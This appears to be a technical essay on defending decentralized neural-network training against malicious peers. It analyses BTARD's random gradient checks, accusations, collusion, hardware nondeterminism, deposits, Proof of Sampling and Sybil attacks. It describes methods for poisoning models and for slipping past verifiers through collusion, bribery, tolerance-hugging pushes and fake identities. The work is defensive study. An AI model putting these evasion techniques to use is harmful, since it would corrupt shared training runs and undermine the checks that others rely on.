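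Rare checks can achieve more against workers who only want to save effort. *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013) analyses a master that assigns tasks to workers who weigh costs against rewards, and finds that verifying results with very small probability can prevent errors even if the workers collude. The master does the verification, so colluding workers cannot corrupt the checks. The result also depends on workers caring about what they stand to lose. A poisoner that wants to ruin a model may accept losing an identity, and then only the limit on the number of its attacks protects the run.

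Goodrich aimed to catch every cheater by having participants check each other. His algorithm first arranges them in circles of four, where each repeats the next one's task. A circle that contains both honest participants and cheaters will produce a mismatch, so the circles that pass are either entirely honest or entirely dishonest. The circles then test one another in a pattern that ensures a large block will agree. If at most 5% of participants are colluding cheaters, they are too few to form such a block, so its members must be honest. Those members can then test everyone whose status is still in doubt.

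This method works only if there are no traitors, Goodrich's term for participants who do their own work correctly but confirm a cheater's false result. BTARD's attackers can act as traitors. An accomplice can compute its own gradients honestly and do harm only by approving a poisoner's work when the draw assigns it to check one. Goodrich notes that with k traitors among n participants, any method certain to find all cheating needs a number of rounds that grows at least in proportion to k. If a small chance of error is acceptable, the minimum grows only like the logarithm of n to the base n/k. In a group of 100 with 30 traitors, that logarithm is about 3.8, close to the four independent validators needed to bring the chance that all of them are traitors below one in 100.

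## Making an untrusted validator's verdict count

An honest validator that finds a false gradient still has to convince the other peers, who can't tell whether the validator is honest or an attacker. A dishonest validator may accuse an innocent peer, approve an accomplice, or approve everything without checking it. BTARD deals well with false accusations but has no penalty for false approvals.

### Accusations that everyone can check

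BTARD does not ask peers to trust the accuser. An accusation proceeds as follows.

1. The validator broadcasts a signed message that accuses the target.
2. Every peer recomputes the target's gradient from the parameters and seed of the disputed round.
3. It compares the hash of each slice with the one the target broadcast, and checks the inner products that the target reported.
4. If anything differs, it bans the target, along with any averaging peer that covered up a false inner product. If everything matches, it bans the accuser.

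Each honest peer reaches its verdict from its own calculation rather than by a vote, so a coalition of any size can't convict an innocent peer. Gorbunov and colleagues cite the Code of Hammurabi for the penalty on false accusers.

An accusation removes the target if it is true and the accuser if it is false. Either way the attackers lose at least one identity, so b attackers can cause at most b accusations in the whole run. With seven attackers among 16 peers, each honest peer has to recompute at most seven extra gradients, however long the run lasts.

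An attacker can't get around this limit by accusing all nine honest peers at once, because peers wait until the end of a step and then process its accusations in a fixed order. When an accusation proves false, they ban the accuser and ignore its other messages.

Peers have to keep the old parameters until the deadline for accusations passes. An honest validator should repeat its calculation before accusing anyone, because an error on its own graphics card would otherwise get it banned.

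### Faults that only one peer can see

Some misconduct leaves no evidence that other peers can check. Suppose peer 3 broadcasts the correct hashes but never sends peer 8 its slice. Peer 8 can't prove that nothing arrived, and the rest of the group can't tell which of the two is lying. Recomputing the gradient wouldn't help, since the gradient may well be correct.

For such cases, BTARD lets any peer remove another without proof, but the peer that does so must also leave the run. An honest peer has reason to do this only to an attacker, and an attacker that removes an honest peer also removes itself. With each removal, the attackers therefore lose at least one identity and the honest peers lose at most one.

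If an attacker removes an honest peer, the number of attackers falls from δn to δn − 1 and the number of peers from n to n − 2. The attackers' new share is smaller than δ if

(δn − 1)/(n − 2) < δ.

Multiplying both sides by n − 2 gives δn − 1 < δn − 2δ, which is true exactly when δ < 1/2. An attacking minority's share therefore shrinks with each removal. With seven attackers among 16 peers, the share falls from 43.8% to 42.9% after one removal and to 41.7% after two. After seven removals, only two peers remain, both honest. If nine of the 16 were attackers, one removal would raise their share from 56.3% to 57.1%.

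Mutual removal keeps attackers from gaining a majority, but it lets each of them take one honest peer out of the run. The run can therefore be unsafe even as the attackers' share falls. The two survivors have an eighth of the original computing power, which would satisfy a saboteur who only wanted to stop the training.

The argument also assumes that only attackers fail to send data. If an honest peer loses its connection after broadcasting its hashes, another honest peer may remove it and leave as well. Peers can often avoid this by waiting for the next round of hashes. If the disconnected peer broadcasts none, everyone can see that it failed and ban it without a second peer having to leave.

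A poisoner that has drawn an honest validator may try to send a removal message that eliminates them both. BTARD processes accusations before removals, so if both arrive in the same step, the peers ban the poisoner and ignore its removal message. But the validator needs about a round to recompute the gradient, and a removal that takes effect during that time would stop it from reporting the poisoner. The attackers would lose one identity, as they would have if the validator had reported, but the group would also lose an honest peer. To prevent this, peers can delay removals until the validators already on duty have reported.

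### Approvals without work

Gorbunov and colleagues let the other peers immediately ban a validator that reports nothing after a public draw. A validator that falsely approves a gradient doesn't face the same risk, because the group recomputes a gradient only after an accusation. Repeating every approved calculation to check the validators would use up the computation saved by sampling.

The group could instead repeat a random sample of approved checks with a new validator. If the new validator finds a false gradient and the accusation holds, the group bans both the target and the validator that approved the gradient. A repeated check can expose two attackers, but only if the original validator was an accomplice or didn't do the work.

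Suppose 30 of 100 peers are attackers who all cheat. One more ordinary check on a random target removes 0.21 attackers on average. Repeating a random approved check removes only 0.16, because most approved gradients are correct. With 49 attackers, repeating a check removes 0.33 attackers, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary check. Repeated checks are therefore a better use of computing power when attackers are close to half the group and cheat often.

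Repeating some approved checks does little to make accomplices report each other. In the group with 30 attackers, the coalition loses one identity if an accomplice reports a poisoner. If the accomplice approves the poisoner and the group repeats the check, the new validator is honest with probability 70/98, in which case the coalition loses two identities. Approving is therefore the better choice for the coalition unless the group repeats more than 70% of approved checks.

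#### Bonuses and planted errors

Paid checkers posed a similar problem for Truebit, a system for outsourcing computation with disputes settled on the Ethereum blockchain. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) considers paying people for each check, but then someone who approves without checking earns as much as someone who does the work. Paying a bonus for each error found rewards only real checks, but if errors are rare, few people will expect to earn the bonus, and the rest will stop looking.

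A bonus also lets attackers earn money by having one of them send a false gradient and an accomplice report it. The bonus must therefore be worth less than the identity they sacrifice. It must also exceed what a poisoner would pay a validator to stay silent, and there may be no amount that satisfies both.

Truebit keeps the bonus and ensures there are errors to find. It occasionally forces the person who does a computation to submit a wrong answer, paying for the wrong answer and penalizing a correct one. Checkers can't tell when this will happen, so they have to check every time. The bonus must be large because it has to cover the checks that find nothing. If one task in 1,000 contains an error, for example, the bonus must be more than the cost of 1,000 checks.

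Large prizes tempt people to learn about planted errors without doing the work, for instance from the person who submitted one. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of these forced errors the "Achilles' heel" of their system.

Peers checking gradients could plant errors that do almost no harm. Changing the last digit of one number gives the slice a different hash but hardly affects the average. A peer could use a verifiable random function to learn privately that it must plant an error in the current round, then prove this to everyone once the verdicts are in. The function's output should also determine which digit to change. Otherwise, an attacker selected to plant an error could send any gradient it liked and claim that the error was planted.

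If 5% of targets carried a planted error, a validator that approved everything would be caught after 20 assignments on average. With 16 peers and one check per step, that would take about 320 steps.

Planted errors catch lazy validators but would miss colluding ones. A colluding validator can check strangers' gradients honestly, report every planted error it finds there, and give a false approval only when the target is an accomplice. If the accomplice has been told to plant an error, it can warn the validator. Having another peer repeat the check can expose both kinds of validator.

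Demanding a result that the validator can't copy deals with laziness with less overhead. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) replaces forced errors with several chosen participants who must each submit an answer, so that none can fail to respond. In BTARD the target's hashes are already public, so a validator could copy them without calculating anything. The protocol could instead require the validator to publish a hash of its own identifier joined to the full gradient. An honest target can verify this hash and accuse the validator if it is wrong, but this doesn't prevent collusion, because a colluding target would give the validator the gradient.

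### When honest peers get different results

All these penalties require two honest peers to get exactly the same gradient from the same data. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models split them differently.

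In BTARD, such a difference could split the group. Suppose half the peers have one type of card and half have another, and an honest validator with one type accuses an honest target with the other. Every peer recomputes the target's gradient. Peers with the target's type of card find that the hashes match and ban the validator, while the others find a mismatch and ban the target. The two halves then average different sets of gradients, and their copies of the model diverge.

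The group could assign only validators that have the same card as the target, but attackers could exploit this by choosing a rare card. If five of the seven attackers and only one honest peer had that card, four of the five possible validators for each of those attackers would be accomplices, so the share of worthless checks on them would rise from 40% to 80%.

#### Fixing the order of operations

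*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) makes different cards produce identical results with a software library called RepOps. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum. RepOps computes different entries in parallel but always adds the terms of each entry in the same order, so the results are identical on all cards that follow the same rounding standard.

The fixed order leaves some of the card's parallel capacity unused. In benchmarks, multiplying large matrices took about 35% longer on an Nvidia T4 and 60–70% longer on an RTX 3090, although the paper's introduction gives a figure below 30%. The table shows the extra time for training whole models and how much work a card would do per hour compared with ordinary training.

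| Model and card | Extra time with RepOps | Work per hour compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, A100 (40 GB) | 67% | 60% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, T4 | 374% | 21% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters, A100 (40 GB) | 312% | 24% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters, T4 | 258% | 28% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning only, A100 (80 GB) | 126% | 44% |

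Any gradient might be checked, so this slowdown would apply to every peer at every step. Even in the best case, the run would lose 40% of its work, compared with one sixteenth when one of 16 peers serves as a validator. RepOps was slowest for Llama on the T4, the card that Gorbunov and colleagues used in their language-model experiment.

RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers, whereas much current training uses 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. It also supports only calculations on a single GPU. This is enough if each peer has one GPU, since a BTARD validator recomputes one peer's gradient at a time, but not if peers split a model across several GPUs.

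Verde also reduces the work of settling a dispute. It is for a client who gives the same training job to several providers, at least one of whom is honest. If their results differ, a referee compares hashes of their intermediate results to find the first training step where they diverged, and then the first operation within that step. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. The providers must repeat parts of the training to produce finer hashes, but with 20 saved points at each level this is less than 6% of the job.

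Peers in a BTARD run could settle accusations the same way, but it would save little work because there are so few accusations. The method would be more useful to peers whose machines can't recompute a whole gradient quickly.

#### Sharing rounding decisions

In optimistic schemes, a client accepts a result by default and has it recomputed only if someone challenges it. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) let each card add numbers in its own order. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the model. The resulting differences between cards usually affect only the digits that rounding removes.

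Rounding alone fails when a value lies close to the boundary between two rounded results. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. But if the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, ordinary rounding correctly gives 2 for both, while an auditor told to round down would get 1. The trainer therefore leaves such values out of its record.

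With this method, three types of Nvidia card produced identical models throughout the training of an image classifier with 23 million parameters and the fine-tuning of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The record of rounding decisions took up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and over 90 for the image classifier, even after compression. Auditors needed only about 20 to 25 of the recorded decisions per step, but the trainer couldn't predict which ones.

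The GPT-2 figure is for a batch of only eight short texts. The record grows with the batch, while the gradient stays the same size. With 256 texts of the same length, the record would be about 640 megabytes, more than the gradient's 468 megabytes. Each peer would have to produce this record at every step and broadcast a hash of it before the draw.

A dishonest trainer can also record false rounding decisions. Srivastava and colleagues point out that if n values lie close enough to a rounding boundary, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ versions of the model. All of them come from the correct data and training procedure, so the trainer can't insert an arbitrary backdoor this way. This limit depends on the auditor following a recorded decision only when its own value is also close to the boundary.

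#### Accepting small differences

*OVIG* sets its tolerance by measuring how much honest results differ. Before training starts, someone runs the same calculation on several types of card and compares the gradients number by number. The differences in each comparison are sorted by size into percentiles, and the limit at each percentile is three times the largest honest difference found there. A gradient passes if its differences stay within the limit at every percentile. A single overall distance would be less reliable, because it could hide a large change to a few numbers.

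*OVIG* calibrated the boundary on ten types of card, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. Before it was tripled, the boundary rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps in any tested configuration. The tripled boundary rejected up to 1.1% of honest steps when calibrated on one dataset and used on another, and none when calibrated on one card and used on others.

The tests included trainers who skipped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, computed at lower precision, or altered the input data. With the tripled boundary, the checks caught every case. The deviations were typically between 700 and over two million times the boundary.

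A more careful attacker can measure the boundary and stay just inside it, but in one experiment this left very little room for poison. The attacker tried to change particular predictions of Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, by adding a small push to the gradient in each of 100 steps. Without checks, it changed 86 of 100 predictions. When it had to stay within the boundary, it changed none, and the 100 steps together covered a median of about 1/71,000 of the distance needed. If the pushes kept adding up, the attacker would need about seven million steps to change a typical prediction.

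*OVIG* reports 14.3% more computation than unchecked training when a committee of five replays 5% of the run. It also calculates that using the rounding records of Srivastava and colleagues would make verification overhead 4.75 times larger and require over 1,000 times more storage. The comparison favours *OVIG* because the training job trained only a small part of the model, while the rounding records have to cover the full calculation.

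#### Using a tolerance in BTARD

Even a low false-rejection rate is a serious problem under BTARD's accusation rule, because every dispute ends in a ban. With one check per step and a false-rejection rate of 0.1%, 10,000 checks on honest peers would lead to about ten disputes between honest validators and honest targets, which is more than the number of honest peers (nine) in the 16-peer example. A short test with no false rejections doesn't rule this out, because a rate of 0.3% would still produce none in 800 honest steps about 9% of the time.

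A wider boundary would help. If it were ten times as wide, honest differences would rarely come near it. On *OVIG*'s figures, an attacker would still need about 700,000 steps of steady pushing to change a typical targeted prediction, and the boundary would still catch the cruder attacks.

A hash can't show whether two gradients are close, so the validator would also need the target's gradient values, just as it needs the rounding record in the method of Srivastava and colleagues. A poisoner could refuse to send them to an honest validator. If only the validator could see the refusal, it would have to leave the run to remove the poisoner. The target should therefore publish the data where every peer can see whether it has done so.

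An attacker can also send a gradient so close to the acceptance boundary that validators using some types of card accept it and those using others reject it. Honest peers would then disagree about whether to ban the attacker, and the group could split as it would with mismatched hashes. *OVIG* leaves the decision to a majority of its committee and assumes that majority is honest. BTARD's peers would have to reach Byzantine agreement on the verdict before acting on it, as they do when a string in the random draw arrives close to the deadline.

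## Setting the number of checks and the penalty

A group that relies on random checks has to decide how many to make per step and what an attacker should lose when caught. Each check leaves the run with one fewer gradient, but more checks let the group ban attackers sooner and reduce any deposits it requires from participants.

### From catch probability to damage

If each false gradient has probability p of being caught, an attacker sends an average of 1/p false gradients before its ban. The total damage is the number of false gradients from all attackers multiplied by the harm each gradient can do.

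Clipping limits that harm, but b attackers can shift BTARD's clipped average by more than the τ·b/n that Gorbunov and colleagues state, where τ is the clipping radius. Their bound holds for one pass of the clipping rule, and BTARD repeats the rule until the result settles, which helps the attackers. Suppose nine honest peers all send 0 for some parameter while seven attackers send enormous values. The first pass moves the estimate from 0 to 7τ/16, or 0.44τ. In the second pass, each honest peer pulls the estimate back by only 0.44τ while each attacker still pushes it by the full τ, so it moves further. It settles at the point x where the two sides balance, so 9x = 7τ and x = 0.78τ.

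With h honest peers, the shift is generally τ·b/h when the honest gradients lie close together. It can be larger when they are so spread out that the rule also clips many of them.

In the 16-peer example with one check per step, the seven attackers send about 124 false gradients before the last ban. Each one shifts the average of a slice by τ/9, so together they can shift it by at most about 14τ over the run. The model's parameters move by this amount multiplied by the learning rate. Honest gradients in later steps may undo much of the movement, but a shift aimed at a few predictions may do more harm than its size suggests.

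The number of false gradients grows roughly as bn/m. A larger group with the same share of attackers has more attackers, and each one is less likely to be checked. The table assumes that a tenth of the peers are attackers who all cheat at every step, and that the group makes one check per step.

| Peers | Attackers | False gradients before the last ban | Total push on a slice | Average number of steps to the last ban |
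|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 2.2τ | 30 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 11τ | 280 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 112τ | 4,900 |

One check per step is therefore adequate for a small group but nearly useless for a large one. If the group instead checks a twentieth of its peers at every step (five checks for 100 peers, 50 for 1,000), the total push stays at about 2.2τ in all three cases. The checks take 5% of the computing power whatever the size of the group.

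The same calculation gives the number of checks needed to keep damage below a chosen limit. Suppose 100 peers want to keep the total push below 5τ. They need three checks per step if ten of them are attackers, nine if 30 are, and 23 if 49 are. Nobody knows the number of attackers in advance, so the group has to choose the largest number it wants to withstand and run the corresponding number of checks at every step.

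### What the convergence bound adds

A limit on the total push does not say how much longer training will take. Gorbunov and colleagues answer that question with upper bounds on the number of steps. The relevant bound for neural networks is the one for non-convex problems, in which the loss can have many separate valleys. The aim is a point where the expected squared length of the gradient is at most ε², which means that the loss is nearly flat there. If the peers know how many attackers are active at each step, the required number of steps is at most of the order

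LΔ₀/ε² + LΔ₀σ²/(nε⁴) + nδσ²/(mε²).

The first term is the work that would be needed to get from the starting point to a flat region without noise. Δ₀ is the gap between the initial loss and a lower bound on the loss, and L measures how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters move.

The second term comes from the noise in honest gradients, which has variance σ². It is divided by n because averaging over more peers removes more noise.

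The third term comes from the attacks and equals bσ²/(mε²), since nδ = b. The attackers send about bn/m false gradients in total. With clipping, each one adds a squared error on the order of σ²/n, for a total of bσ²/m. The average over K steps is bσ²/(mK), which falls below ε² once K exceeds bσ²/(mε²).

Halving ε multiplies the second term by 16 but the third by only four. When ε is small enough, the noise term is therefore the largest, and the attackers add little to the training time.

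The clipping radius in the proofs depends on the number of active attackers, which peers do not normally know. Without that number, peers average without clipping, and the only restraint on attackers is the limit on how far an average may lie from most peers' own slices. In the proofs, this limit is about 3.9σ/√(n − m), nearly four times the typical noise in one honest slice. A single attacker can shift the average by most of this limit, so the squared error in an attacked step is of the order σ² instead of σ²/n. The third term becomes n²δσ²/(mε²), which is n times larger.

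This version is much less favourable to large groups. If the number of peers grows tenfold and the share of attackers stays the same, the noise term falls to a tenth. But the attack term grows 100-fold if the number of checks is fixed, and still grows tenfold if the number of checks also grows tenfold. Checking a fixed share of peers keeps the damage constant only when clipping reduces each attacker's influence in proportion to the size of the group.

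The constants that these formulas omit are large enough to reverse the comparison. Working through the proofs gives the third term a factor of about 92,400 with clipping and 335 without. The guarantee with clipping is therefore better only above about 276 peers. For 100 peers with nine attackers and ten checks, bringing the attack term alone down to σ²/100 could take 8.3 million steps with clipping and 3 million without. The bounds are useful for seeing how damage scales with n and m, but they are far too loose for planning the length of a run.

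They also apply only when attackers are at most about a tenth of the peers, b ≤ 0.1(n − m). With 16 peers and one check, this allows one attacker, but the experiments had seven. The language-model experiments used the variant of BTARD with additional gradient clipping, because the model's original training method already clips gradients. The theorems on that variant allow slightly more attackers but cover only convex problems, where the loss has a single valley, so no theorem in the paper covers its language-model experiments.

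### BTARD's experiments

Gorbunov and colleagues first trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. Sixteen peers each processed eight pictures per step for 25,000 steps. Seven of the peers behaved honestly until step 1,000, then attacked at every step until the group banned them. The researchers repeated each test five times and tracked the model's accuracy for at least 2,000 steps after the last ban.

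The weaker of the two clipping radii tested (τ = 10) affected almost no gradients in normal training, while the stronger (τ = 1) affected almost half of them. Without attacks, final accuracy compared with ordinary averaging was 0.1% better on average with weak clipping and 0.6% worse with strong clipping.

Some attacks were easier to spot than others. In the crudest, attackers reversed their true gradients or all sent the same random direction, in both cases scaled up 1,000 times. In others, they trained on wrong labels, sent gradients that were 1,000 steps old, or sent a reversed and scaled-down copy of the honest average. In the subtlest, "A Little Is Enough", they coordinated to shift their gradients while staying within the normal spread of honest ones.

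With strong clipping and one validator per step, the model recovered from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two validators. Strong clipping works well against huge gradients, but it makes the average behave more like a median, which "A Little Is Enough" was designed to shift. Weak clipping was more vulnerable to huge gradients. A group therefore has to choose the clipping radius and the number of checks together, because the checks must quickly end the attacks that clipping misses.

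Starting the attacks at step 10,000 made no significant difference. With three attackers instead of seven, one validator was enough at either clipping strength. The rival methods Gorbunov and colleagues tested, which relied on a trusted server and did not ban anyone, failed against most of the attacks.

The group usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. The formula predicts an average of 37 steps, with only about one run in 1,000 lasting more than 100 steps and fewer than one in 100,000 lasting more than 150. If "usually" means that some runs took longer than 150 steps, the checks caught attackers more slowly than the formula predicts.

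The second set of experiments trained the language model ALBERT-large on text from Wikipedia, with 16 peers, seven of them malicious, and one validator per step. Attacks began at step 1,000 or step 5,000. Some raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered much faster than it could have reached the same loss if training had restarted. Recovery was again faster with strong clipping. Without attacks, BTARD's loss was at most 1.3% higher than with ordinary averaging.

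These tests left out "A Little Is Enough", the hardest attack on the image classifier, because attackers would have needed an extra round of averaging among themselves at every step. It is therefore unclear whether one validator would have been enough for the language model.

The largest test used 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, with four validators per step. Each of the two attacks had only one run because of the cost. The damage from reversed gradients peaked about 20 steps into the attack. In both runs, the group banned all 31 attackers in 100 to 150 steps, and the model caught up with the attack-free run after about 150 steps.

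The gap between theory and experiment is clearer here. By the same calculation, banning 31 attackers among 64 peers with four checks per step should take about 51 steps on average, with a well below 1% chance of needing more than 100. Late reports or skipped checks could explain the difference, but Gorbunov and colleagues do not discuss it. A group that wants to rely on a calculated p should first measure how quickly its own system catches test attackers, and until then allow for two or three times as many false gradients as the calculation predicts.

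All the tests measured general performance, either accuracy or loss, but an attacker may prefer to change a few specific answers and leave the rest alone. In the *OVIG* experiment, small pushes over 100 unchecked steps changed 86 of 100 targeted predictions. Seven attackers in the 16-peer example can send 124 false gradients, so a targeted attack might well succeed before the last attacker is banned, although later honest training could weaken its effect.

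The models are also small by present standards. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and ALBERT-large about 18 million, compared with 72 billion for Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B and Agora used other defenses, so their success doesn't show whether peer recomputation works at a larger scale.

### Deposits

Some open networks require participants to pay a deposit, which they lose if they are caught cheating. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) supports the use of incentives by citing earlier work showing that, with current theoretical understanding of deep learning, it is hard to verify training both efficiently and with provable security. If cheating is unprofitable, verification can be less thorough.

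Suppose a participant gains G from each cheat that goes undetected and loses its deposit S when caught. A single cheat brings an average of (1 − p)G − pS, which is negative if

S > G(1 − p)/p.

Cheating repeatedly does not change the condition. A participant who cheats until caught succeeds 1/p − 1 times on average and then loses the deposit, so cheating is profitable only if (1/p − 1)G is more than S.

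For p = 0.0375, the deposit must be more than 25.7 times the gain. In BTARD, the peers apply a false gradient before they ban its sender, so the attacker profits from the last cheat too, and the deposit must exceed G/p, or 26.7 times the gain.

Collusion raises the required deposit because it lowers p. If every validator in the 16-peer example were honest, p would be 1/16 and the deposit would need to be 15 times the gain. The six accomplices raise this to 25.7 times the gain. The table gives the minimum deposit for 100 peers with ten checks per step.

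| Colluding attackers among 100 peers | Catch probability p | Minimum deposit as a multiple of G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 10 |
| 30 | 0.071 | 13 |
| 49 | 0.052 | 18 |
| 90 | 0.010 | 98 |

The group can also lower the deposit by making more checks. With two checks per step instead of one, the 16 peers need deposits of 12.3 times the gain, but they lose an eighth of their gradients instead of a sixteenth.

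The deposit needed to deter cheating depends on G. A lazy participant who sends made-up gradients saves only the cost of computing them, so if a gradient costs one cent to compute, a deposit of 26 cents is enough. If someone outside the run would pay $1,000 for each poisoned gradient, the deposit has to be more than $25,000, and every honest volunteer has to post it too. Large deposits also make wrongful convictions more expensive. If one check in 1,000 wrongly convicts an honest target, each peer in the 16-peer group would lose its deposit about once every 16,000 steps.

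Taking a deposit is harder than banning a peer. Each honest peer in BTARD recomputes a disputed gradient and can then ignore the cheater without the other peers' agreement. But a deposit sits in a shared account, and whoever controls the account needs a single verdict. If the peers vote on that verdict, attackers who hold a majority can take honest peers' deposits. An outside judge would have to repeat the calculation, or just one operation of it using the method in *Verde*.

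### Proof of Sampling

In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) propose a protocol that combines random checks with deposits. Their main application is a network of servers that run AI models for paying users, so the servers answer requests rather than train models. They claim that the protocol has a unique Nash equilibrium, in which everyone is honest. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own strategy.

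In the version for AI models, a randomly selected server answers the user's request. With a fixed probability q, a second randomly selected server answers the same request. If the answers match, both servers receive a reward R. If they differ, the whole network votes on who was wrong, and the cheater loses a deposit S. Let C be the cost of computing an answer and r the share of servers that collude. Zhang and Wang's condition for honesty is

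q(1 − r)(R + S) > C.

A server that cheats saves C on every request. With probability q(1 − r), the network repeats the request on an honest second server, which exposes the cheater, who then loses both the reward R and the deposit S. With R = 1.2C, S = 150C and r = 10%, repeating 0.735% of requests is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

The fixed checking rate avoids the problem that Truebit faced, where checkers who earn money only by finding errors stop looking when errors are rare. In Proof of Sampling, the second server earns its reward whether or not it finds an error. Zhang and Wang calculate that with voluntary checking like Truebit's, undetected fraud would affect 0.98% of requests, assuming a successful checker earns 100C. *Games in Public Announcement* (Liu and Zeng, 2025) analyses similar games, in which validators gain nothing from examining a valid claim, and proposes a change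 that reduces the losses.

But the figure of 0.735% assumes that a cheater gains nothing beyond the ordinary reward and the saved computation. If each successful cheat also brings an outside gain G, putting it into Zhang and Wang's general theorem gives

q(1 − r)(R + S + G) > C + G.

This adds rewards and computing costs to the earlier deposit condition. With the same values for R, S and r, the required checking rate rises quickly.

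| Outside gain from a successful cheat | Share of requests to check |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| 10C | 7.6% |
| 100C | 45% |
| 1,000C | 97% |
| More than about 1,350C | Checking every request is not enough |

The condition is meaningful only when colluders have less than a third of the votes, although it appears to allow any share of colluders below 100% as long as the network checks often enough. A verdict requires two thirds of the votes, so colluders with more than a third can block the punishment of any cheater, and colluders with two thirds can punish honest servers.

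The value of r also excludes servers that join a cheater after the draw. In the numerical example, a cheater stands to lose 151.2C, while the second server earns 1.2C for an honest answer. The cheater could pay the second server many times that reward to give a matching false answer and still save money. If such offers are possible, any profit-seeking server is a potential accomplice, and r may be close to 1.

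The claim that the honest equilibrium is unique also depends on the assumption that two wrong answers never match unless the servers collude. In Zhang and Wang's own example of cheating, a server runs a 13-billion-parameter model and charges for one with 70 billion. Their system gives both servers the same random seed and makes the calculation exactly repeatable, so two servers that independently used the smaller model would give the same wrong answer.

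If all servers do this, a server that switches to the larger model still earns only R, even if the answers differ and it wins the vote, but it pays more for computation. It has no reason to switch, so universal cheating is also an equilibrium. Giving the honest server part of the cheater's deposit would remove this equilibrium if the bonus exceeds the extra cost of the larger model. Gradient checking needs the same precaution if peers can all save work by the same shortcut, such as skipping half of each minibatch.

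According to *verifiable inference in ai*, a page by Hyperbolic, which developed the protocol, the checking rate varies with a server's reputation and deposit, and new servers face more checks. The condition allows the checking rate q to fall as the deposit S rises. A lower rate for a good reputation is safe only if that reputation is worth money to its owner. A server that intends to leave soon loses nothing by ruining its reputation, and the lower rate makes its last few cheats less risky.

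### Attackers who do not care about money

A competitor or a hostile government may want to sabotage a model, and its G may be far larger than any deposit an ordinary volunteer could afford. The deposit then sets a price for the attack but does not deter it.

With 100 peers, ten attackers and ten checks per step, an attacker sends 11 false gradients on average before it is banned. If a banned peer loses a $1,000 deposit, each false gradient costs the attacker about $91. The ten attackers together would lose $10,000 for about 100 false gradients. That would discourage someone who hoped to earn $50 from each, but not a competitor who would gain a million dollars if the run failed.

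Deposits can still help the group recover. If repairing the effects of one false gradient costs D, a deposit of D/p covers the average damage an attacker does before the group bans it, whatever its motive. With D = $50, the deposit is $550 per peer. This works only if the group can estimate the damage, which is difficult when the attacker has changed a few answers that nobody thought to test.

More checks limit a determined saboteur more reliably than larger deposits do. Doubling the deposit doubles the cost of an attack, but the saboteur may be able to afford it anyway. Doubling the checks roughly halves the number of false gradients that each identity can send. Neither measure protects the run for long if a banned attacker can return under a new name.

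## Admitting new peers without admitting one attacker many times

The basic form of BTARD starts with a fixed list of peers, which can only shrink as the group bans attackers. Volunteer runs need new peers to replace machines that leave. But an identity is only a pair of cryptographic keys, which any computer can generate in a fraction of a second, so one attacker can apply to join under as many identities as it likes.

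### What cheap identities undo

A Sybil attack weakens several defenses at once. In the table, nine honest peers make one check per step while a single attacker joins under more and more names.

| Attacker's names | Attacker's share of the group | Chance that an honest validator checks a given name in one step | Average number of false gradients per name up to a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.100 | 10 |
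| 7 | 44% | 0.038 | 27 |
| 20 | 69% | 0.011 | 90 |
| 91 | 91% | 0.0009 | 1,100 |

An attacker's extra identities don't need graphics cards, since making up a gradient takes almost no computation. Once they outnumber the honest peers, clipping fails too. If 20 of them send the same enormous value and there are only nine honest peers, the clipped average settles within half a clipping radius of that value.

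Bans become ineffective because the attacker can replace a banned name for free. This also removes the limit on false accusations. An attacker with an endless supply of names can make a false accusation at every step, and can abort every random draw that turns out badly for them.

### Douceur's result

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority, a large group can't in practice prevent one attacker from joining under many names. Machines on a network receive only messages from each other, so the only direct evidence that two names belong to two machines is that together they can do something one machine could not. Douceur suggests three such tests: replying within a short time, storing a large amount of data that can't be compressed, and solving a puzzle that takes many attempts.

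A powerful machine can still pass such tests as several weak ones. The test must be easy enough for the weakest machine the group wants to admit, so a machine with four times the resources of that one can pass under four names. Volunteers' machines differ by about this much. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes an open run with more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards, organized by Pluralis, the company behind Agora. He puts the speed of an Nvidia T4 at about 8.1 trillion operations per second and that of an RTX 3090 at 35.6 trillion.

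The group also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can pass the test under one name, then reuse the same machine to pass under any number of others.

An entry puzzle is a weak defense. If each puzzle takes five seconds of processor time, a single processor can solve 300 in 25 minutes. In an experiment in *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), 300 false identities made up 30% of a network that voted on whether to accept new versions of a model. The vote was right 62.8% of the time when newcomers had to solve such a puzzle, and 84.2% when votes were weighted by past contributions. But the false identities in the weighted vote had not built up a record of useful work, which a patient attacker would do.

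### BTARD's probation period

Gorbunov and colleagues use gradient computation itself as the test, and they never stop testing. Gorbunov and colleagues propose the following procedure.

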